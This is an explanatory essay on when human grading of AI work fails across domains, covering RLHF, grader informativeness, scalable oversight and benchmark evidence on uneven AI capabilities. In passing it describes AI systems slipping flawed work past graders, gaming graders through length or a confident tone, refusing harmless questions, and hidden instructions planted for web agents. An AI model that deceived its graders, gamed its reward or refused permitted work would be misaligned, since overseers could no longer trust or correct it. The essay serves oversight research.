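# Uneven AI capabilities and when human oversight fails in each domain

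## How people grade AI work, and what it means for grading to fail

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means people, alone or with tools, judging an AI system's work well enough to correct it, whether during training or once the system is in use. A grader is the person or system that does the judging, such as a contractor choosing the better of two chatbot answers or a programmer deciding whether to keep AI-written code. AI systems are now far better than people at some tasks and worse at others, an unevenness that researchers call jaggedness. People may therefore lose the ability to grade AI work in one field years before they lose it in another, but they may also lose it nearly everywhere at about the same time. The question of which is more likely is unclear until we define what graders do and what would count as their failing.

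### Where human judgment enters

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error, with a numerical reward for doing well, so somebody has to write down what earns the reward. For many tasks nobody can. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, got around this by asking people to compare. Contractors read a description of one or two sentences, then watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and picked the clip they preferred. A typical choice took them three to five seconds. From these choices a neural network, the reward model, learned to score clips so that the predicted chance of a person preferring clip 1 to clip 2 is

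$$\frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}}$$

where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the total scores of the two clips. The program then practised against the reward model, which could score everything it did, while people gave feedback on less than 1% of its interactions. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip.

This method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Much of its appeal is that graders only have to recognise good behaviour, so the contractors did not need to know how to steer the robot's joints. Christiano and colleagues also built in an assumption that people answer at random 10% of the time. Random mistakes make the reward model less precise. A mistake that graders make consistently does more harm, because the reward model learns it as part of the goal and the program is then trained to pursue it.

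Chatbot developers adopted this method. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes how they first train a language model to follow questions, then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally optimise the language model against that reward model. RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Where a program can check an answer, as with a mathematics problem that has a known solution, developers use the check itself as the reward. They also use AI judges. Lambert estimates that, as of 2026, a human preference judgment costs about a dollar or more, sometimes over ten dollars per prompt, while an AI judgment costs less than a cent. For tasks with no checkable answer, an AI judge can score the work against a rubric, a list of criteria for that particular request, which is often also written by a language model. People then no longer grade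 the work directly, but someone still has to decide whether the rubrics and judges are sound. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is noisy but has little bias, while AI feedback has little noise but a lot of bias. He finds that companies still treat human data as a major technical advantage.

People grade again before a model's release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two versions of one model, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, describes a panel of specialists in chemical and biological defence who scored, from 0 to 4, how much the model would help someone planning a catastrophic attack. Two of the chemists rated it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it a zero. When experts using the same rubric disagree this much, it is hard to treat any single score as a measurement of the model alone.

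The rest of the grading happens in daily use, and there is far more of it than organised grading. Programmers read the code an AI system writes, and lawyers check its citations. MIT Sloan's summary of the paper "Some Simple Economics of AGI" describes people reviewing output line by line while the systems produce more code than any individual can audit, and the code often ships anyway.

### Scalable oversight, and two lines that cross

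Dario Amodei and colleagues named this difficulty "scalable oversight" in 2016. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) compares two definitions to show how the term's meaning has since changed. Amodei and colleagues used it for the problem of making good use of limited human oversight in training, which would arise however skilled the graders were. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Askell and colleagues defined it as supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the relevant skills, which shifts the concern from graders' time to their ability. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) includes both concerns, attributing the problem to the cost of frequent human evaluation and to behaviour too complex for people to evaluate. In what follows, scalable oversight means methods for keeping human judgment of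 AI work reliable when the AI is better at the task than the judge.

In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike (2023) illustrated the second version of the problem with a graph of task difficulty against AI progress. One line, showing the hardest tasks that AI systems can do, rises. The other, showing the hardest tasks that people can reliably evaluate, stays flat because AI progress does not by itself make people better at evaluating. Leike expected RLHF to start failing around the point where the lines meet.

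His proposed way past that point was to have AI systems help people evaluate. A model that points out a possible bug leaves the human with the smaller job of confirming it. Early experiments on assisted graders gave some encouragement, but *Comprehension Audits* knew of no documented case of a leading AI company using such a protocol in production. The idea also has critics. *Safetywashing* (2024) records the complaint that scalable oversight amounts to asking how to get very capable systems to do what we want, which would make it ordinary capabilities research under another name. (It files this among intuitive arguments that it calls dubious, along with several arguments in favour.)

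Leike's picture has a rising line for AI ability and a flat line for people's ability to judge AI work. If AI abilities are jagged, each domain needs its own version, with its own rising line and its own height for the flat one. The lines meet at a crossing date, when AI work in that domain passes what its graders can judge. The human line may not stay flat. Better tools or records can raise it, and it can fall if fewer people learn a skill that machines have taken over.

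### Why checking is often easier than producing

Hope for oversight rests largely on the assumption, stated in a set of slides by Leike (2019), that for many tasks evaluating outcomes is easier than producing the right behaviour. For example, spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and buyers can choose between phones they could not build. Computer science has a related formal conjecture, P ≠ NP, which implies that for some problems a computer can quickly check a proposed solution but cannot quickly find one.

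The assumption that work is easier to check than to do fails often enough to matter. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* orders tasks by how hard they are to check relative to doing them. A Sudoku is slow to solve but trivial to check, while adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. Checking every factual statement in an essay may take longer than writing the essay, and a sentence recommending a diet of bison and broccoli takes seconds to write but years to test on a population. Preparation, such as writing an answer key for a competition or a thorough set of tests for a program, can make later checks easier.

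Grading also becomes harder if an AI system is trying to slip something past the grader. CeSIA's textbook chapter *Oversight* points out that someone attacking a piece of software needs only one hole, while the person vouching for its security has to rule out all of them. The grader would be in the same position as that second person. A partial defence is to reject whatever is unclear and ask for a version that is easier to check. This also rejects some good work, and whether that is acceptable depends on how much good work is lost.

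Even where checking work is easier than producing it, checking gets harder as the work does. Suppose that judging a result takes a tenth of the effort of producing it. A grader can then check up to ten times as much work as they could produce, but a system that can do a hundred times as much will exceed that limit. The gap between checking and producing delays the point at which people can no longer check the work, but may not prevent it.

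### A measure of whether grading works

We can score graders with Youden's index, which medicine uses to score diagnostic tests. Let *s* be the share of good work that a grader accepts and *f* the share of bad work that the grader accepts. Grader informativeness is *s* − *f*. A perfect grader scores 1, a grader who accepts good and bad work equally often scores 0, and a grader who accepts bad work more often than good work has a negative score.

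Suppose 900 of 1,000 pieces of AI work are good, and a grader has *s* = 0.95 and *f* = 0.5. The grader accepts 855 of the good pieces and 50 of the 100 bad ones, so about 94.5% of the 905 accepted pieces are good. An organisation that audited them would find a fault in roughly one in eighteen and might well conclude that its review was working, even though the grader accepted half of the bad work and has an informativeness of only 0.45.

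Now let the grader get worse at spotting bad work, until *f* = *s* = 0.95. The grader accepts 855 good pieces and 95 bad ones, and 90% of the accepted pile is good, exactly as in the pile before anyone looked at it. A weighted coin that came up "accept" 95% of the time would have done the same job. The whole difference between a grader who stops half the bad work and one who contributes nothing is a move from 94.5% to 90%, which is easy to miss, and easier still if the AI system is improving in the meantime:

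| Share of AI work that is good | Good share of accepted work, *s* = 0.95, *f* = 0.5 | Good share of accepted work, *s* = *f* |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 65.5% | 50% |
| 90% | 94.5% | 90% |
| 99% | 99.5% | 99% |

If an organisation moved from the middle of the table, where the grader is somewhat useful, to the bottom right, where the grader is useless, the quality of its accepted work could still rise from 94.5% to 99%. Good results are therefore poor evidence that oversight is working. A grader helps by catching bad work, which becomes rarer as systems improve but not necessarily less harmful.

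Plain accuracy misleads for the same reason. The grader in the example is right 90.5% of the time, but someone who accepted everything unread would be right 90% of the time. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) reports a real case in which two judges looked for policy violations in 1,000 AI responses, 83 of which contained one. The first judge was right 90% of the time but missed 36 violations, while the second was right 85% of the time and missed 20. Someone choosing by accuracy would have picked the first judge, although the second scored higher on Youden's index, 0.61 to 0.49.

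Their argument for the index goes beyond one awkward case. If a share *x* of a system's work is good, a grader accepts a share *sx* + *f*(1 − *x*) of it. Compare two systems whose true shares of good work differ by Δ*x*, and their acceptance rates will differ by

$$(s-f)\,\Delta x$$

A grader thus multiplies real differences in quality by its informativeness. With *s* − *f* = 0.45, two systems whose work is good 90% and 80% of the time score only 4.5 points apart. At zero, they score the same. Informativeness is what counts for training, because a system improves by getting more reward for better work, and a grader with zero informativeness gives better work no extra reward. The system instead learns whatever else sways the grader, such as length or a confident tone.

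Computing *s* and *f* requires knowing which work was good, and people often can't tell where oversight is in trouble. Leike (2024), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the task as a yes-or-no judgment in which the true answer exists but nobody has it. Running a piece of code to see what happens, or paying a better expert for a better label, works only while such tests and experts exist. His alternative is to insert a flaw into a real piece of AI work, show each reviewer either the original or the flawed copy, and compare how often they accept each. If a share *g* of the originals was good, and the inserted flaws pass as easily as natural ones, the difference in acceptance is *g*(*s* − *f*). This understates informativeness somewhat, but it falls to zero when informativeness does. The second condition may not hold, because Leike warns that natural-looking flaws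 are difficult to make, and a grader who catches clumsy ones may still miss the kind that a capable system produces by itself.

A grader's average over a whole domain can also mislead, because reviewers may be excellent on routine work and useless on the few pieces that carry most of the consequences. Oversight therefore fails in a domain when grader informativeness is close to zero for the AI work that matters, or when people grade too little of that work. If people grade only a share *c* of the work and let the rest through, informativeness over all of it is *c*(*s* − *f*). For example, a reviewer whose informativeness is 0.45 but who sees only a tenth of the output provides an overall informativeness of 0.045. This limit applies less to training, where a reward model can generalize from a few judgments to many cases, though it spreads the graders' errors just as widely.

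### Skill, time and evidence

Tasks can be hard to verify in different ways. *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, compares treating "easy to verify" and "hard to verify" as natural categories to dividing birds into ravens and non-ravens. For oversight, it is enough to separate three shortages, because each has different remedies.

When a grader lacks the skill to judge a piece of work, bad work looks like good work, and *f* rises towards *s* however long the grader spends on it. In Anthropic's tests, some of the model's errors were hard to spot without such skill, including quantities wrong by a factor of ten or more and figures that turned out to be guesses. Users who knew how to challenge the model caught these errors more often, while others carried them forward. A lack of skill among graders can itself be hard to detect, as a related exercise shows. Five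 biologists with doctorates, each working with an expert in language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence of a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. Independent specialists graded the plans and could not reliably tell which came from teams with plant-disease expertise. Anthropic concludes that the model largely closed the gap between generalists and specialists. That may be right, but graders who missed important differences would have given much the same scores, and the specialists did notice at least one trade-off that the model had not flagged.

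Grading can also fail because graders have the skill but not the time. Any competent programmer could judge any page of the code in MIT Sloan's account, but nobody can read all of it. In this case *c* falls while *s* and *f* stay the same, at least until reviewers start to skim. More graders or quick automatic checks would help. One reader of the LessWrong essay expects AI systems to take over tasks that are hard to verify only because checking takes a lot of time or money much sooner than tasks that are hard to verify for other reasons.

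The last shortage is of evidence, which neither expertise nor extra time can fix. Nobody can know today whether the bison diet lengthens life. *LLM verification* (Cunningham, 2025) distinguishes properties that depend on human judgment, which AI has made easy to check, from properties that depend on facts about the world, which remain hard to check. For the second kind, informativeness depends on when the work is graded. The best specialist may be near zero on the day of the decision, while an ordinary clerk who has the trial results a decade later may be near one. Outcome feedback, meaning evidence from the world that shows whether the work was right, helps, but it can arrive after the decision it should have informed.

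Most domains have all three shortages to some degree, but one of them stops grading first. That shortage is the domain's binding limit, and spending money on the other two helps little until it is eased.

### Being outperformed is a different matter

An AI system can do a job better than people do without oversight failing. A model may forecast a hurricane's path better than any meteorologist, but people can grade the forecast within days by comparing it with the storm's actual path. *Safetywashing* also observes that human-level supervision does not hold back forecasting systems. Leike made a similar point in 2023, that people can judge a chess program by who won, without having to follow its strategy.

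Conversely, AI-written code can be worse than a good programmer's and still escape oversight because there is too much of it to read. AI can therefore pass people at doing the work long before or long after it passes them at judging it, so both dates are worth watching in any domain.

Grading work by its outcome has limits, however. For some work the outcome comes late, and for other work nobody wants to wait for it. One of Leike's examples from 2024 is whether an AI agent's long series of actions harms a person, which no one would choose to find out by letting the agent carry them out. Many other tasks are fuzzy, meaning they have no agreed test of success, so people have to grade them by judgment. Examples include summarising a text well and deciding whether a piece of research was worth doing. In July 2024, Leike said that people hired to evaluate chatbot answers could usually tell whether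 they were good, but he did not expect that to last.

### One domain at a time, or a broad wave

There are two main answers to when oversight stops working. The first is that it fails one domain at a time, because both of Leike's lines differ from field to field. Wei holds that AI systems are easiest to train where everyone agrees on what a good solution is and where checks are fast, easy to repeat and reliable. He therefore expects AI's abilities to be uneven, and much stronger at checkable tasks. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy likewise expects mathematics and code to advance faster than creative and strategic work. If they are right, AI will surpass people soonest where its work is easiest to check, which is also where being surpassed harms grading least. The order of AI's achievements would then be a poor guide to the order of oversight failures. The first serious failures may come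 in fields where AI is merely good and the checks are poor.

On the second answer, grading fails in many fields at around the same time. Human graders in every field read at about the same speed, have the same limited attention, and are similarly swayed by fluent explanations, while a general-purpose model gains many abilities at once. If these shared limits constrain grading before field-specific ones do, crossing dates will fall close together across subjects.

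How close together failures in different fields must be to count as a wave depends on how long a remedy takes. Suppose mathematicians lose the ability to grade AI work two years before biologists do. If a method that worked for mathematics can be adapted to biology in six months, the biologists have enough warning. If adapting it takes five years, the two failures are effectively simultaneous.

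## How uneven AI abilities are

Whether people lose the ability to grade AI work one field at a time depends partly on how evenly AI systems improve. Their abilities look uneven compared with people's, since a system can be expert at mathematics but bad at counting. The differences among AI systems look much simpler, because a model that beats its rivals on one test usually beats them on most others.

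### Moravec's paradox and the jagged frontier

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that high-level reasoning took relatively little computation, while low-level perception took a great deal. The observation became known as Moravec's paradox because people generally find reasoning harder than perception. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) mentions a later case, the 2020 language model GPT-3, which handled complex language tasks but could not do simple arithmetic reliably.

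The word "jagged" comes from a 2023 experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and colleagues. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) recounts that, with a language model's help, 758 consultants did much better on tasks within the model's abilities but worse on a similarly hard task beyond them. "Jagged" describes a frontier of ability that takes in some tasks and leaves out others that people find equally difficult. Newer models have long since replaced the one in the experiment, so its particular strengths no longer matter. The result is still striking because the help made competent professionals worse at a task in their own line of work, which suggests that they often failed to notice when the model was wrong.

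*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes two properties that would make AI errors hard to catch. The errors are local, so a correct answer to one question is weak evidence that the system will answer a similar-looking one correctly. They are also opaque, because wrong answers look as plausible as right ones. If a system were bad at all statistics, a grader could check every statistic, but errors scattered among good answers of the same kind are much harder to guard against.

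### Measuring unevenness against people

Morris and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, proposed a way to put a number on jaggedness. People are uneven too, so a model counts as jagged only where its pattern of strengths differs from the human one. For each task *i*, they take the model's score $x_i$, subtract the human average $\mu_i$ and divide by the human standard deviation $\sigma_i$, which measures how widely people's scores vary. The result is a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which the model beats or trails the average person. They then clip it at a limit *C*, for instance 3, so that one wildly superhuman result does not swamp everything else:

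$$z_i=\max\left(-C,\ \min\left(C,\ \frac{x_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right)\right)$$

The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of a model's own z-scores over *N* tasks, where $\bar z$ is their average:

$$J=\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(z_i-\bar z)^2}$$

The index is 0 both for a model that matches the average person at everything and for one that beats the average person by two standard deviations at everything. A low index therefore doesn't show that humans can oversee a model. If AI systems became equally superhuman in every domain, any spread in crossing dates would have to come from differences among graders.

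Morris and colleagues give an example using two Google models and two tests. AIME 2025 is a mathematics competition for strong American school students, scored out of 15. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples.

| | AIME 2025 score | z-score | ARC-AGI-1 score | z-score | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (average ± standard deviation) | 6.24 ± 3.5 | 0 | 64.2% ± 22.8% | 0 | |
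| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 | 1.99 | 41% | −1.02 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 | 2.29 | 75% | 0.47 | 0.91 |

With two tasks, the index is half the distance between their z-scores. It fell from 1.50 to 0.91 because the newer model gained about 1.5 standard deviations on the visual puzzles but only 0.3 in mathematics.

That is real progress on the puzzles, but weak evidence that AI abilities are becoming more even. The index fell partly because the tests have maximum scores. A model with full marks on both would have z-scores of 2.50 and 1.57, and hence an index of 0.47, so the index had to shrink as scores approached the maximum, regardless of any change in abilities that neither test covers. The human baselines also aren't comparable, because people who take the AIME are unusually good at mathematics. Compared with ordinary adults, Gemini 3 Pro's mathematics z-score would probably reach the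 limit of 3, and its index would be about 1.27. Replacing the puzzles with a test of counting objects in photographs could also produce a different trend. Morris and colleagues offer the numbers only to illustrate the method, and leave the measurement of actual models to later research.

### Why the unevenness might last

In an October 2025 talk, *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Helen Toner of CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argued against assuming, as many people do, that the gaps will fill in as AI improves. She gave four reasons why AI might stay uneven.

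Toner, like Wei and Karpathy, puts checkability first. Toner's examples of work that is hard to check include business strategy and choosing summer camps for several children. Choosing camps is not very intellectual, but it involves friends, reviews, dates and accreditation, and there is no obvious way to score the answer.

Some work also depends on context that nobody can paste into a model's input. A code base is ideal because it is already text. Toner contrasts it with the job of a colleague who manages research finances and has to know several awkward university systems, which guidance documents are out of date, and whom to call for an exception. A third difference is whether anyone is trying to make the system fail. A research team using AI has no such opponent. A company that exposes an AI agent to the open web has to expect hidden instructions in what the agent reads, and a military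 user faces an enemy with a strong motive to plant them.

Toner's last reason is physical work, which is a larger part of office and laboratory jobs than it seems. Some materials research already suits robots that mix powders and measure the product, but her husband, a chemist, builds parts in a machine shop, finds that they don't quite work, and builds others. An experienced colleague could advise him by video call, which counts as remote work, but that advice draws on decades of handling equipment.

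These causes affect oversight differently. When work is hard to check, AI systems learn slowly and graders struggle too, so it is unclear which will improve first. When AI systems lack context, people who have it keep an advantage in both doing and judging the work. The university's finance manager would notice at once that a model had followed an obsolete form. If Toner is right about context, human oversight of such jobs should fail late, even if the jobs look routine.

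Toner does not present any of these barriers as permanent, and says that lasting jaggedness is compatible with AI eventually surpassing people at most or all things. She is interested in the order in which abilities arrive and the time between them. Some of her examples also became outdated quickly. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, asked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would need no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. The model screened 22 ideas, read public agendas from 201 city and county governments, and designed a service that tells equipment sellers which park and water projects are coming up. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed to get the plan from a team of his MBA students. He stopped before finding out whether the model could run the business, partly because he worried that it would take customers' money and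 give them something poor in return. This more or less fits Toner's argument, since the model wrote a good plan but its service was never tested on customers, who are the only people who could judge it.

### A common factor behind the scores

An AI model's skills are linked, so we can predict a lot about its coding from its mathematics scores. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared how different benchmarks, or standard tests, rank the same models. A rank correlation is 1 if two tests put the models in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The median was 0.79 between tests in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and only a little lower, at 0.68, between tests in different categories.

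Principal component analysis is a way to look for the same pattern across many tests at once. Each model is a point in a space with one axis per test, and the first principal component is the direction in which the cloud of points is longest. A model's position along that direction is a weighted sum of its test scores, with the weights chosen to account for as much as possible of the variance, the total spread among models. The second component accounts for as much as possible of the remaining variance, and so on. A single number describes each model fairly well when the cloud is long and thin, but not when it is round.

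The share that goes to the first component follows from the correlations. If *k* tests all have the same correlation *r* with each other, it is

$$\frac{1+(k-1)r}{k}$$

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, studied 12 benchmarks with an average correlation of 0.79. At that average, the formula predicts that the first component explains 81% of the variance, and the actual share was 79.4%. A dominant first component therefore restates the high correlations and should not count as separate evidence.

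In Epoch AI's late-2025 analysis, *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component accounts for about half the variance in benchmark scores. All its weights are positive and fairly similar, so it amounts to being good at tests in general. Other estimates are higher. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used a related method on 156 models and 10 benchmarks and found a single factor explaining 75% of the variance. In human intelligence tests, the first component typically accounts for 40% to 60%, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026).

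High correlations between AI models' test scores do not show that AI systems have a more unified intelligence than people do, because samples usually mix old and new models, and the newer ones are better at nearly everything. Testing people aged 5 to 25 would also produce very high correlations between arithmetic and vocabulary, because older children know more of both. Epoch AI warns of this problem in its own data, where scores on one benchmark run from a 2019 model to a 2025 one. When Zhu removed the part of each score that a model's release date predicts, the general factor's share of the variance that tests have in common dropped from 74.5% to about 60%, which is still large. Model size may have a similar effect, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) expects the first component to be largely a proxy for size.

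Benchmark scores also seem to reflect more than the common factor. Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and tried to predict its scores from the rest. By the usual statistical criteria, the data contained only one factor, but three factors predicted the hidden scores better than one. The advantage was modest, and it reversed under a different family of prediction methods.

These correlations don't show that AI abilities are equally strong relative to people. Suppose three models have z-scores of 1, 2 and 3 in mathematics, and −2, −1 and 0 in counting objects. The two tests correlate perfectly, and the first component accounts for 100% of the variance. Yet each model is three standard deviations better at mathematics than at counting, relative to people, and has a jaggedness index of 1.5. Correlation measures whether scores rise and fall together across models, while jaggedness depends on how far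 apart a model's abilities are at a given time. Both affect crossing dates, since abilities that improve together can still reach the human level years apart if they start at different levels.

The ADeLe Team, researchers who build an alternative set of scales, make a related criticism. A method based on differences between models cannot find an ability that every current model has or that every current model lacks, so it would miss a weakness they all share. The choice of tests makes this worse. Zhu had to leave out the only benchmark that used images because too few models had scores on it, and the clearest weaknesses turn up in image tasks.

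### Deep and contingent explanations

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the common factor in benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does on tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only raise that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities, and each takes its own work to improve. Scores still rise together because developers work on all of them to meet customer demand. Benchmark results would look roughly the same in both worlds.

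The second principal component had high weights on tests where the model acts as an agent using a computer, and negative weights on video, vision and advanced mathematics. The five models with the highest scores on it were all Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and without a similar effort in mathematics its models had not become exceptional there. This is slight evidence for the contingent world, although the component was only on the edge of statistical significance. Developers also spend heavily on specialised training tasks for particular industries, which would be odd if progress in one area reliably spread to the rest.

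A better test would use a benchmark that measures something unusual and that no developer has trained for. If scores on it closely tracked general capability, that would favour the deep explanation. Such a benchmark is hard to find because outsiders do not know what the models saw in training. Unusual benchmarks also get more attention when leading models do badly on them, so the ones people hear about are a biased sample.

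The deep world corresponds only loosely to a broad wave of oversight failures, and the contingent world only loosely to failures one at a time. In a contingent world, the order of progress follows developers' spending, and a developer with enough money can push for progress in every field at once. Epoch AI thinks the leading companies have the resources to keep doing so for as long as growth and investment continue. The two worlds do differ in how much warning graders get. In a contingent world, graders can see their field's turn coming by looking at what developers are buying data for. In a deep world, models could surpass the graders in a field that no developer had ever thought about.

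### Best performance and dependable performance

Most benchmarks score a model on one attempt, or on the best of several. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how consistently models get easy questions right over repeated attempts. The questions needed no expertise, such as counting the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that had no steam rising from them, or naming the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The researchers kept a question only if some model in a test panel had got it wrong at least once and at least three out of four people had got it right. They then wrote three close variants of each, so the final exam had 136 families of four questions.

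Each of 18 models answered every question six times. If a model gives *c* correct answers out of six, the chance that four attempts drawn from the six are all correct is

$$\binom{c}{4}\Big/\binom{6}{4}$$

A model that answers correctly five times out of six ordinarily scores 83%, but only 33% by this measure. Multiplying the scores for a family's four questions gives the chance of getting all 16 attempts right. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, and in every family they could get at least one of 16 attempts right. But they got all 16 right in only 85.8% of families on average, ranging from 80.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries, but 29.4 points behind on getting all 16 attempts right.

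GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time on single tries. If its mistakes had been random, it would have got 16 in a row right only about 70% of the time. It actually did so 92.4% of the time, which means its failures were concentrated on a few questions that it nearly always got wrong. Averaged over all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model never answered correctly and half from questions that it sometimes answered correctly. A grader can find the consistent failures by testing once, but the intermittent ones can pass a test and then appear in use.

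A model's performance on one question was also a poor guide to its performance on similar ones. Among the top 12 models, most of the question families with any failures had them on just one of the four questions. In one spatial puzzle, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, giving 78 wrong answers out of 108, while the other three versions together had 11. The consultants' experiment showed the same local unevenness on much harder material, so a reviewer who spot-checks similar tasks may learn little about the next one. In Go, such gaps stayed hidden even in a program that beats every human player.

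Errors in visual perception, chiefly misjudged positions and miscounted objects, accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a separate set of 2,876 visual questions that are easy for people, also finds consistent weaknesses. Longer reasoning does little to fix them. When Kelly and colleagues cut Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its dependable success fell by 42.4 points on mathematical and rule-following tasks but by only 3.1 points on vision. Across kinds of question, human and model accuracy had a correlation of −0.64, so models tended to do worse on questions that were easier for people, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always solved.

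The exam is not a fair sample of everyday questions, because its makers picked questions that had tripped up earlier models. It also doesn't show that people are more dependable than models. People answered 90.8% of the final questions correctly, which is below the single-try scores of the best models, even though the selection favoured people. Kelly and colleagues did not ask people to repeat the questions or try the variants. A person who made random errors at that rate would get 16 in a row right only about a fifth of the time, though people's mistakes may be as clustered as the models' are. Until someone runs that test, the exam shows that models are less dependable than their usual scores suggest, and that they fail on different questions from people. That difference helps oversight, because people can still catch errors they would not make themselves.

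The results also bear on Epoch AI's two worlds. Claude Fable 5.2 came ninth and had the lowest vision score of the top nine models. A year earlier, the component analysis had found the same weakness to be characteristic of Claude models. A single general ability would not explain why the weakness persisted. Fable 5.2's tendency to refuse harmless questions explains only 2.5 points of its overall shortfall.

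### Whether the profile is evening out

*Humanity's First Exam* covers several successive models from the same companies, so it allows a rough comparison over time. The table gives the share of question families that each model got right on all 16 attempts.

| Model | Mathematical and rule-following tasks | Vision | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.5% | 73.9% | 18.6 points |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.3% | 90.2% | 8.1 points |
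| Claude Fable 5.1 | 70.8% | 30.5% | 40.3 points |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 83.3% | 62.4% | 20.9 points |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 69.6% | 29.2% | 40.4 points |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76.8% | 42.0% | 34.8 points |

The gap narrowed in all three pairs and roughly halved in two of them. Most of the vision scores have margins of error of ten points or more either way, and mathematics had less room to improve. Still, on this evidence, the best-known weakness in AI abilities is shrinking fast.

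Krakauer's analysis, by contrast, suggests that abilities have become less correlated. On a set of four benchmarks, the first component's share of the variance fell from 92% among models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64% after reasoning models arrived in late 2024. But the later figure is based on only four models, too few to establish a trend, and Krakauer treats it as provisional.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) measures a model's abilities without comparing it with other models. Its system, ADeLe (annotated demand levels), defines 18 abilities in advance, such as attention, logical reasoning and knowledge of the natural sciences, and rates each test question from 0 to 5 or more for how much of each it demands. A model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time, provided that the question's other demands are lower. Meta's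 Llama-3.1-405B, for example, reached 4.3 on the natural sciences. These profiles predict fairly well which questions a model will get right. In a test on kinds of task it had not seen, a predictor was given one question that GPT-4o answered correctly and one that GPT-4o got wrong, and it rated the first as more likely to be answered correctly about 85% of the time.

The scales stay fixed as new models arrive, so they are better than correlations for testing whether abilities are evening out. Scores for 21 language models rise with release date on every group of abilities, mostly along straight lines. But the first version of ADeLe cannot settle whether today's systems are becoming more even. Abilities can all rise without converging, and a level 4 in attention may not be as rare among people as a level 4 in chemistry. This version also covers only text and has no questions above level 5,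 which the strongest models have already passed.

Mollick, writing in November 2026, thinks the gaps have moved. He calls Fable 5.2 "Jagged AGI", almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer, and says its shortcomings are no longer simple errors or invented facts. He asked it to rebuild a famously demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the next included a childish game about ringing bells. The model also gave confident readings of poems that didn't take into account what Auden had written about them. It fixed each problem within minutes, but only after Mollick pointed it out. The miscounted mugs show that simple errors still happen, though they may be rare in the sort of work Mollick does. If he is right about the direction, the remaining weaknesses are increasingly in fuzzy tasks,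 where graders can disagree about whether there is a weakness. Mollick himself was not always sure whether the fault lay in the model's taste or in his instructions.

AI abilities also vary within a single field. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes coding agents' performance in AI research as uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of the checks on training runs and 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models. These tasks all belong to one occupation, and one person often does them all in the same week. A single forecast crossing date for such a field averages over tasks that AI systems may master years apart.

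## The argument that oversight fails one domain at a time

The argument for separate failures runs as follows.

1. AI abilities differ from domain to domain.
2. The limits of human graders also differ from domain to domain.
3. These differences are large compared with the speed of AI progress.
4. AI work therefore passes its graders at widely spaced dates, and the early failures give warning of the later ones.

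There is good evidence that AI abilities and graders' limits both vary by domain. It is much less clear that they vary enough to outweigh the speed of progress. The conclusion also depends on people noticing the early failures.

### How far apart AI abilities are

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, summarises a model's ability by its time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that horizons have grown exponentially in other domains, as in software, but that their levels differ between domains. METR expects horizons to span several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

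Capability gaps between domains can be large. According to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), time horizons in computer use, where an agent has to look at a screen and click, are 40 to 100 times shorter than in software and reasoning, though they are growing at similar rates. With a gap of that size, an agent that could complete half of the programming tasks that take a person eight hours would complete half of the screen tasks that take a person 5 to 12 minutes. The common factor in benchmark scores does not rule out a gap this large.

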